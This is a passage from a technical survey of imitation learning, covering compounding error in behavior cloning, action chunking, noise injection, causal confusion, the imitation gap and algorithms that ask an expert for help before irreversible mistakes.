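where c depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. Over 100 steps the error grows by a factor of about 130, and over 200 steps by a factor of about 17,000, unless it reaches the limit c first. The theorem covers every learner whose action changes smoothly with the current state, including one that adds the same random noise in all states. The training method makes no difference as long as the learner only has recordings, and neither does knowing the cost function.

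The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. With one choice of the paper's constants, the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the action of two numbers, u and v:

System A: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v

System B: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, y′ = 0.2y + v

Both systems settle to zero without control. In system A, x would grow by 40% a step on its own, but y counteracts this growth. In the relevant recordings, x is always zero, and the expert chooses u = −0.6y and v = 0 in both systems.

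A learner that copies this cancels the effect of y on x, but it still has to choose how u should respond to x, say by adding ax. Each step then multiplies the deviation in x by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. The deviation shrinks in A only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the deviation grows by 15% a step in either system, and 0.001 becomes more than 1 after 50 steps.

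The initial deviation comes from other episodes, which start in a region where the expert follows a complicated curve. The learner can't learn that curve exactly, so it leaves the region with a small error in x.

Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built on this idea, and random actions did better than all the trained policies. As training went on, behavior cloning got better at predicting the expert on held-out recordings and worse at controlling the system.

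The difficulty depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it could act for one step with x away from zero, it would see which system it was in and could choose a safe value of a. Environment access is therefore enough here, without expert queries.

### When the dynamics may be unstable

The result is stronger if the system may be unstable without the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which any learner that has only recordings loses on the order of min(2^H · ε, 1), even if its policy acts randomly, changes abruptly or uses the whole history of the episode. The expert can stabilize these systems, but the learner can't tell how from the recordings.

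The theorem requires a state with many dimensions, about 61 for an episode of 1,000 steps. With a single dimension, a learner can sometimes stabilize the system without the expert. Suppose it knows that x′ is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u, but not which. It can apply u = −1.5x at one step and u = 1.5x at the next. If the first action is right, it brings x to zero. If it is wrong, it triples the deviation, and the second action then brings x to zero.

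Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the expert's recorded states are spread out smoothly in all directions, plain behavior cloning loses at most on the order of H times its error on the recordings, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. This guarantee requires the expert to stabilize the system, but the system need not be stable by itself. The recordings of a skilled, consistent expert may lack the required spread, because the expert's states are bunched together.

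### Executing several actions without looking

Most recent robot policies differ from the simple ones in the theorem. Many use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can help. In a stable system, feedback between the system and an imperfect policy causes the harm. There is no feedback during a chunk, so deviations have time to fade.

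They prove that with sufficiently long action chunks, the learner's squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times its squared error on the recordings, however long the episode is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The policy has to execute the chunk, so predicting eight actions and using only the first doesn't help. The proof also assumes that the learned actions would stabilize some imagined system, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

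The guarantee fails for unstable systems. In the one-number example, a disturbance at the start of an eight-step chunk would grow about 26-fold before the policy next observed the system. Robot arms often avoid this problem because the policy only outputs target positions, and a separate controller moves the arm to them and corrects small deviations. In simulated tests, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer chunks greatly improved success at hanging a tool on a stand. On HalfCheetah, where the policy controls the joints directly, chunking made performance far worse.

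Diffusion policies, another common choice, start from random numbers and gradually refine them into an action, so the amount and shape of the randomness can depend on the state. In the system with the unknown sign, a policy could pick −1.5x or 1.5x at random at each step. Each pick has a 50% chance of bringing x to zero, and a wrong one triples the deviation. After seven steps, the chance that x is still not zero is below 1%, but in that case the deviation would be about 2,000 times its initial size.

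This shows how randomness can help, but doesn't prove that trained diffusion policies use it this way. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and chunking reduced the error further. They also prove that, for a broad class of random policies, a version of the loss that gives more weight to rare large failures still falls more slowly in the worst case than the prediction error as recordings are added.

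### Shaking the expert's hand

Because the demonstrations don't show how the expert recovers, engineers can disturb the expert's actions on purpose. In noise injection, the expert chooses an action, the machine adds a small random amount before executing it, and the dataset keeps the action the expert chose. In the one-number example, noise might push x to 0.1, and the expert's next command would be −0.15, which is enough to determine k.

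Zhang and colleagues prove that this avoids exponential growth even if the system is unstable without the expert. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the squared deviation is at most on the order of

H · (squared error on the recordings) / σ²,

where σ is the size of the noise. More noise therefore helps, up to a limit set by how smooth the system and the policies are. The clean half is necessary because noise moves the expert away from its usual path, and a learner trained only on noisy episodes may copy that path poorly.

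Random noise is enough because, like the learner's mistakes, it enters the system through actions. Noise pushes the expert furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples.

On HalfCheetah, noisy demonstrations collected all at once worked about as well as DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than noisy demonstrations, partly because the learner's rollouts were poor. Recording the noisy actions instead of the expert's intended ones ruined the learner's performance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated queries in this setting.

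That is a serious challenge to the case for interaction, but it has limits. Noise injection needs new demonstrations, so it can't help when only existing recordings are available. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and policies, but forces change abruptly when a gripper touches a cup. Random jolts may also be unacceptable in delicate work. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction would add.

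### Turning actions into tokens

Another remedy is to make the actions discrete. Many robot policies borrow their architecture from language models and divide each action into bins, so that the learner predicts a bin and the log loss works again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* gives bounds for this approach. If rounding moves an action by at most ε_q and each step is worth up to one point, the loss for an expert that acts partly at random is on the order of

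H · √( log|Π| / n ) + H² · ε_q.

The first term shrinks with more recordings, but the second doesn't. With 100 steps and ε_q = 0.001, the second term is about 10 points, ignoring constants. Finer bins reduce it, but they give the learner more actions to tell apart. For a deterministic expert whose actions change slowly enough with the state, the rounding loss can grow in proportion to H instead of H², which would make it about 0.1 points in the example. No offline method of the type studied can improve on that in the worst case.

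The bounds require stable dynamics and a policy that rarely jumps to a very different action when the state changes slightly. Evenly spaced bins suit the second condition, but a learned quantizer, which picks representative actions to fit the recordings, may violate it. Even when the quantizer's average rounding error is tiny, the policy may lose a constant fraction of the available reward.

The paper also proposes a method that doesn't need the smoothness condition. The learner trains a model of the environment, plans a whole episode inside it and then carries out the planned actions, in effect as one long chunk, without observing the states it reaches. This makes the rounding loss proportional to H, but the learner needs an accurate model as well as a stable system.

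### Human corrections on real robots

None of these remedies uses the learner's own mistakes, which are the usual source of corrections in robotics. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the robot and takes the controls when it gets into trouble, and the person's actions become training data. Unlike in the original DAgger, the robot always follows the expert's commands while the expert is steering, so the expert can see the effect of each correction.

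In *Recova* (2026), fine-tuning on data collected this way raised a robot's mean success rate from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. In the task of drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The fine-tuned policy was trained on more data than the original one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the robot's own mistakes.

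A robot has to be reasonably competent before corrections are useful. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) recommends waiting until the original policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time before collecting corrections. In its method, operators nudge the robot while the policy keeps running, and a second network learns what to add to the policy's actions. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes IntervenGen, which saves labor by turning a few human interventions into many synthetic ones.

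Researchers also differ on which data to keep and when the operator should step in. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, trains only on the human's actions and drops the first moments of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) also tests training on complete corrected episodes, including the parts the robot handled itself. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), operators can preview the robot's planned motion and replace it before the robot makes a mistake. The rejected plan then serves as the dispreferred example in a preference pair.

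### Is compounding error the reason for chunking?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, used HG-DAgger to test whether chunking helps by limiting compounding error. If so, corrections should reduce the need for long chunks. In their main task, a simulated robot screws a leg into a table top. The policy received only the last two camera frames and predicted 15 actions, and the team varied how many of these the policy executed before the next observation.

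Zeng and colleagues found that a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations did best when it executed actions in chunks of six. When the demonstrations came from a program that used only the last two frames, executing one action at a time worked best. They then made the program behave more like a person, with pauses and repeated attempts to line up the leg, and longer chunks became useful again. Two frames can't show how long a pause has lasted, so a policy that uses them to choose each action may keep pausing. Policies with 16 or 20 frames of memory didn't need long chunks.

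They then ran three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections each. Success rates shifted slightly in favor of shorter chunks for the policy that copied the memoryless program, but didn't shift noticeably for the one that copied the more human-like program. Compounding error did matter when there was little data. After only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless program did best with four actions at a time, but this advantage disappeared at 200. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues, who used 100 demonstrations or fewer in the tool-hanging task, saw such a clear benefit from chunking.

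The HG-DAgger test covered one simulated task, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for compounding error elsewhere, especially in unstable systems. Lazzati, Stachowicz and Chen (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, attribute the benefit of chunking to less compounding error, a better fit to experts who rely on the past, and an effect similar to averaging several policies. In their tests, policies that choose single actions from observations with random delays performed as well as chunking.

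The corrections in Zeng and colleagues' test fixed missed insertions and failed screwing. They didn't stop the robot from repeatedly lining up the leg, because the corrections also depended on history that wasn't in the policy's input.

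## When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

A human operator remembers what a robot tried ten seconds ago, while the robot's policy may receive only two camera frames. Engineers often give the expert extra information on purpose, for example by training a camera-only policy to copy an expert that can read exact positions from a simulator. The guarantees for behavior cloning assume that learner and expert see the same state. If they don't, the learner may keep making the same mistakes however many demonstrations it gets.

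A similar failure can occur even when the learner sees everything it needs, so it helps to separate the two.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other network gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

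Training doesn't correct this because the rule "brake if the light is on" fits nearly all the data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver stops five times for 40 frames each. The rule is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

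This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. A typical symptom is that extra information makes the policy worse. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen in the Atari game Pong, the network got better at predicting held-out expert actions but worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them. But when driving, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

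The remedy is to train one network with random parts of its input hidden, then find out which parts it should use, either by comparing the total rewards of whole episodes or by asking the expert about states where the different versions of the policy disagree most. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, comparing rewards over tens of episodes removed most of the harm. Expert queries also worked on Hopper, with far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for a similar result. On the Atari games, only the rewards helped.

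Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that none of this is a problem of causality. The pedestrian is visible in the image, so with unlimited recordings that include every kind of situation, behavior cloning would learn to brake for pedestrians. In their view, the failure comes from limited data or a limited policy class. The learner's few errors fall at the moments that matter and then compound. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

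| Regime | Can the learner copy the expert? | Do recordings cover the learner's states? | What keeps the loss linear in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least thinly | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Expert queries |

In the Goldilocks regime, no state is more than C times as common in the learner's rollouts as in the expert's. If the learner makes errors at rate ε on the recordings, behavior cloning loses at most the smaller of CμHε and H²ε. Suppose a learner driving a car spends 10% of its time near the curb, while the expert spends only 0.1%. Then C is at least 100, but the recordings still contain some examples of steering away from the curb. Running the learner in a simulator shows how often it gets near the curb, so training can give those examples 100 times as much weight. If the weights are perfect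 and the weighted error rate is ε, the loss is at most μHε, and no new expert labels are needed.

Spencer and colleagues couldn't show this advantage on the usual benchmarks because plain cloning already did too well. With 25 expert trajectories, cloning scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,487 for the expert, although it fell short on Ant (3,353 compared with 4,186). They concluded that the field needed harder benchmarks.

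Both sides describe the same failure, and its name matters less than whether more varied recordings would fix it. They would fix the brake-light case, at least in principle. In practice, engineers still find fixes case by case. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents an entirely offline method for policies that repeat their previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies misleading inputs by changing an episode's starting state, without rewards or expert queries. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that any existing fix for one case works in other cases, and querying the expert online is the general but resource-intensive alternative.

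If the pedestrian were visible only to the driver, unlimited recordings would not be enough. Spencer and colleagues agree on this point.

### Observing an action and choosing one

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is. If the expert chooses box 1, an observer can conclude that the prize is there, but someone who picks box 1 by tossing a coin learns nothing about where the prize is until they open the box.

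To observe an action is to see what someone else chose, perhaps for reasons that are out of sight, so the action is evidence about those reasons. To choose an action without knowing the hidden facts produces no such evidence, and only the consequences are informative. In the notation of causal inference, with θ for the hidden location of the prize,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½,

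where "do" marks an action that the learner chose itself.

A sequence model trained to predict the next item in expert recordings has nothing to mark which past actions are its own. Its actions enter its input in the same form as the expert's did in training. So after picking box 1 at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, as if the expert had chosen it. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

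The error gets worse when the model acts repeatedly. In their next example there are five slot machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, change by a factor of

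(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2.

The first ratio is the evidence from the pull, and the second is the evidence from its result. A failed pull doubles the odds in favor of the arm that failed. If the imitator treats the pull as its own choice, the first ratio drops out and the odds fall to a third.

| Failed pulls of arm 3 in a row | Probability that arm 3 is best, if the pulls count as the expert's | If they count as the learner's own |
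|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.3% |

In one simulated run, arm 1 was the best, but the imitator that treated its own pulls as if the expert had made them chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds. It won five times. Researchers call this kind of repetition latching.

More recordings don't help, because the 33% figure is correct for the recordings. The expert had a reason to pull arm 3, so arm 3 is the best arm in a third of the recorded episodes that begin with a failed pull of it. The figure is wrong only for episodes in which the learner pulled the arm.

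The same can happen in a conversation. If a language model guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may later treat that guess as a statement from someone who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when other inputs reveal the hidden information, as a detailed prompt might.

### Labels for the learner's own history

DAgger separates the learner's actions from the expert's, because the learner acts and the expert only supplies labels. Suppose the learner, not knowing which arm is best, begins many training episodes by pulling arm 3 and winning nothing. Arm 3 is the best arm in only 7.7% of these episodes, so the expert's next label is "arm 3" in about 14% of them. In recordings with the same opening, the expert pulls arm 3 next about 27% of the time. A network fitted to the labels learns the 14% figure without needing to be told who chose each action.

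Recordings can't replace these labels. If the learner pulls arm 3 where the recorded expert pulled arm 1, the recording doesn't contain what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with arm 3 can't supply it, because a different arm may have been best in that episode. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the bias remains "no matter how expressive the agent model is" and however large the dataset. Developers can avoid the queries if they have a model of what the hidden information might be and how it affects the expert. They can then calculate the right-hand column of the table directly, but nobody has such a model for most real tasks.

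Labels help only under certain conditions. For hidden information that stays the same throughout an episode, *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives three: the history must eventually reveal the information, the expert must be able to recover from the learner's early mistakes, and the learner's policy class must contain a policy that acts like the expert once enough is known. The learner's average loss per step can then go to zero as episodes get longer. For DAgger, this average is at most μ times the error that remains late in the episode. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones the learner can't avoid, and in some tasks the loss is that large.

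Methods such as GAIL, which compare whole rollouts with the demonstrations, also achieve this guarantee without expert queries, because the learner's rollouts contain the consequences of its own choices. If the hidden information changes at every step and affects only one action each time, the learner can't infer it from history in time to use it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden information that varies within an episode.

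Swamy and colleagues tested a similar five-armed task for 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. The learner that treated its actions as its own matched the expert except when feedback was pure noise. The learner that mistook its actions for the expert's matched the expert in some settings, but in others it stuck with its first arm and was right in only one episode in five. A small change in the settings could move it from success to failure, and the odds calculation suggests why. If the best arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failed pull would cut even this learner's odds to about a third instead of doubling them. A less reliable expert also makes the problem milder, because its actions are weaker evidence. Both learners calculated exact probabilities instead of using trained networks, so the test isolates the faulty inference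 but doesn't show how often real networks make it.

Results were similar in two tests with trained networks, where a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that the expert knew. On HalfCheetah, the learner was told only whether it was too fast or too slow, and on Ant it did not see the target until step 200. Adding the last five steps of history made behavior cloning worse. DAgger's performance didn't fall sharply, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better. Each result comes from four runs.

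### Two doors and the price of looking

In the slot machine task, the learner gathers information just by playing. Expert labels can fail when the learner has to do something the expert never needs to do.

Suppose a reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and opening a door ends the episode. The expert knows which door is right and opens it, earning 1. The learner doesn't know, but it can look first at a penalty of 0.1.

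At the start of an episode, the expert's label is "left" half the time and "right" half the time. It is never "look". If the learner opens the left door with probability p and the right one with probability q, its average log loss is

½ log(1/p) + ½ log(1/q).

The log loss at the start is smallest at p = q = ½, where it is about 0.69. The fitted learner never looks and earns 0.5. A learner that looks 90% of the time, opens the right door afterwards and otherwise guesses would earn 0.86, but its log loss at the start would be about 3.0. Training would therefore move a learner away from this better policy. More labels would only bring the fitted learner's split between the doors closer to even.

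Having the expert label the states the learner visits doesn't change this. If the learner happens to look during an early rollout, the expert will label the next state with the correct door, which teaches the learner how to use what it saw. But the expert will still label the starting state with a door rather than with looking.

Having the expert report the value of each action, as AggreVaTe requires, does not solve the problem, because those values don't reflect the information the learner gains. Each door is worth 0.5 on average, while looking is worth 0.9 because the expert takes over afterwards and opens the right door. By the same calculation, a button that costs 0.05 and does nothing would be worth 0.95, so the learner would press the button instead of looking.

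A learner trained on its own rewards can discover that looking and then opening the correct door earns 0.9, but it has to learn both steps together. If it looks and then picks a door at random, it earns 0.4, which is less than it gets by guessing straight away. Looking is better than guessing straight away only if the learner then opens the correct door more than 60% of the time. Expert labels can teach this second step, which is a reason to combine them with rewards.

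### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) define the imitation gap as the difference between the expert's policy and the learner's best possible copy of it. They prove that a learner who sees less than the expert ends up with the average of the expert's policy over all the situations that look the same to the learner. In the two-door task, this means the learner chooses each door with equal probability.

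In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and the learner starts in the middle and can see only nearby cells. The expert labels the correct move "left" in half the episodes and "right" in the other half, so the imitator moves left or right at random at each step until it sees an end. If the ends are ten cells away and it can see one cell ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with nine for a learner that picks a direction and sticks to it.

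Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, tested a task similar to the two-door task. In Tiger Door, an agent can make a detour to press a button that reveals where the goal is. Each action loses 2 points, reaching the goal gains 20 and hitting the hazard loses 100. The expert knows the layout and scores 6. A learner that doesn't know the layout can score 2 at best, by pressing the button first, but the imitator walked straight to a possible goal and averaged −54. In a second task, the imitator crossed a frozen lake without being able to see the weak ice and averaged −26.6, while walking around the lake would have scored 4. The imitator did this badly in both tasks even though its DAgger-style training gave it expert labels in the states it visited.

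Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't find a good policy within the available budget in either task. The useful action may be too hard to find by chance. Weihs and colleagues built a task around this difficulty. One door always gives a reward of 1 but requires a code that the learner has to discover. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the expert knows which one gives 2. A learner trained by imitation scored −0.59 because it opened the uncoded doors at random. A learner trained only on reward scored 0, the same as one that never finds the code.

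The paper's own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It trains a second policy purely by imitation and checks in each state how well that policy reproduces the expert's action. Where the match is good, the main policy learns mostly from the expert, and elsewhere it learns mostly from rewards. In a realistic simulation of walking to a given point in a building, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of episodes, compared with 79% for rewards alone and 77% for imitation alone. When the task was to find an object, it succeeded in 30% of episodes, slightly below rewards alone (32%) but far above imitation alone (14%).

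Warrington and colleagues change the expert instead. Their algorithm, A2D, repeatedly adjusts the expert so that the learner imitating it earns more reward. In Tiger Door, the expert should then start pressing a button that it doesn't need itself. A2D was the only method they tested that reliably found the best policy in both tasks. It requires an expert that developers can retrain, so it doesn't work when the expert is a fixed program.

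Training can also use hidden information without putting it in the labels. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains robots with rewards and uses extra sensors only to estimate how good each action was. The policy never receives the extra data, so looking around can be rated as a good action.

Developers can sometimes choose an expert that doesn't rely on information the learner lacks. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) reviews the experts that researchers use for planning problems and compares several on one task, assigning arriving patients to physicians. A full-information expert plans with knowledge of every future arrival. A deterministic expert replaces the unknown arrivals with a single forecast, and a two-stage stochastic expert decides before it knows which of many possible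 futures will occur.

Interactive labeling with DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly for the full-information expert. With the other two experts, a single batch of recordings was enough for the learner to do well in new cases. The two-stage expert consistently produced the best policies, so in this task copying an expert that faced the learner's uncertainty worked better than asking more questions of one that knew the future.

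## When a mistake cannot be undone: asking before acting

DAgger depends on the learner making mistakes, because the expert only labels states that the learner has already reached. A mistake in a racing game sets the learner back part of a lap, but one made by a surgical robot or a car on a public road may be impossible to undo.

A mistake is irreversible if no later action can make up for it, even if the expert takes over at once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a learner that must press one of two buttons. One leads to Heaven, where every later step earns a point, and the other leads to Hell, where no step ever does. The learner can never leave either place. If it presses a button at random, it has a 50% chance of ending up in Hell, where it loses 999 points over 1,000 steps. DAgger would then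 ask the expert what to do in Hell, when the answer no longer matters. The learner could have avoided the whole loss by asking the expert one question before its first action.

Most of the theory assumes that mistakes can be undone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that earlier proofs about imitation cover only tasks that restart, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. A learner could avoid irreversible mistakes by asking the expert at every step, but then it would never work on its own. The harder goal is to stay close to the expert's performance while asking less and less often.

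### Acting only where plausible models agree

The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues starts with a list of possible models of the expert, each with a prior weight. At every step it does the following:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the expert chose.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
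3. Give each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
4. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, let the expert act with the leftover probability.

Suppose two models remain. One predicts that the expert goes left with probability 90% and right with probability 10%, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 10%, and defers to the expert with probability 30%. If any remaining model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

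The guarantees require the true model of the expert, with prior weight w, to stay among the remaining ones. This happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, and the imitator then never does anything that the expert would never do. Let θ_t be the probability of deferring at step t, and A the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E( θ_1³ + θ_2³ + … ) ≤ s, where s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

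The sum can stay finite only if deferring becomes rare, although it may never stop. They also bound the probability of any event that the expert would cause with probability p. For very small p, the imitator causes it within t steps with probability at most on the order of

t² · s / (log(1/p))³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but very slowly. For a one-in-a-billion accident, the denominator is only about 9,000, while s is normally enormous, so the bound is useless for most ordinary risks.

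In a simulation, the expert was a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients. Each choice had four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and the agent varied them at random according to each client's taste. A client would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching that taste. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it needed about 487 answers from the agent on average for roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the number of queries only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, so it greatly overstates how often this imitator asks.

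The method has two practical weaknesses. Developers have to set α well below w without knowing w, and the list has to contain an exact model of the expert. If it doesn't, the remaining models may all agree on the wrong action, in which case the imitator won't ask the expert.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between situations instead of Bayesian calculations, which are often impractical. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of avoiding it over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes the probabilities and learns only from the answers of an expert, called the mentor.

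The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's own chance. Ordinary online learning requires only that the average loss per step goes to zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps may meet that standard, but any one of those mistakes could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that the total regret goes to zero as T grows, and that the share of steps on which the learner queries the mentor does too.

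They assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalization. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and π_m is the mentor's policy, then

| μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption is not enough. The impossibility proof treats each situation as a random number between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly dangerous in the middle and harmless at the edges, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

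With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1, at least 90% of the sections never get a query, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of these unqueried sections. Each wrong action has an average probability of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner's worst-case regret goes to 1 if its share of queries goes to zero.

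Both regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor can go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The formal condition is finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of actions the class can produce when an adversary picks the situations. If the situations are random enough, a weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough.

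The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random times it queries the mentor and uses the answers to update the weights. At each step it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from those that occur.

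The number of queries depends heavily on n, the number of values needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) over T steps. For a million steps, that means asking at 10% of steps when n = 1 and at 72% when n = 10. A camera image contains thousands of values, which would put the figure close to 100%.

The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, which a robot could often do by standing still. Plaut and colleagues extended the result to earning reward in an environment that never resets. They did not need a new algorithm, because the old guarantee holds for every function μ that satisfies local generalization, even if "catastrophe" means ending up in worse situations than the mentor would. They also reduced the query rates in the example to about 3% and 53%. They describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm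 isn't ready for practical use.

### Asking on novelty or risk

Robotics researchers have to decide without such guarantees when a robot should ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives control to a human when a state is novel or risky. It treats a state as novel if several policies trained on different samples of the demonstrations propose very different actions, and as risky if a separate network predicts that the robot will probably fail.

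Each trigger can miss cases that the other catches. For example, placing a ring over a cylinder may be familiar to the robot but still require great precision. A third possible trigger, predicted disagreement with the human, can cause needless questions because an arm moving through empty space can take many equally good paths. The operator sets a target rate for questions, such as 1% of steps, and the program chooses thresholds that would have triggered questions at about that rate in the states the robot has visited so far.

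Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The intervention counts below are averages over successful training episodes.

| Method | What triggers help | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Nothing | None | None | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 3.9 | 20 | 24% |
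| LazyDAgger | The same, with longer interventions | 1.5 | 13 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | A human watching the robot | 1.5 | 20 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Novelty | 1.0 | 8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Risk | 0.8 | 35 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 0.9 | 44 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human about 40% less often than HG-DAgger, but the human performed more than twice as many actions. ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate may therefore come partly from more human data. Which method burdens the human less depends on how burdensome an interruption is. Hoque and colleagues count the time lost in switching as well as the actions, whereas the cost ratio used by Li and Zhang applies to each answer separately.

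Interruptions matter most when one person supervises several robots. In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots and played a memory game between requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next-best method, and participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21.

These experiments don't show that the method is safe when mistakes are irreversible. The risk network learns partly from episodes in which the robot failed, and a ring stuck against the cylinder ruins only one episode. A robot that must not fail would need to get information about failures another way, such as from a simulator.

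### A learner that is confidently mistaken

All these rules depend on the learner noticing that it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The program, trained with rewards instead of demonstrations, learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

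Trinh and colleagues let the program ask a second program for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when unsure, and about as well as using a standard anomaly detector.

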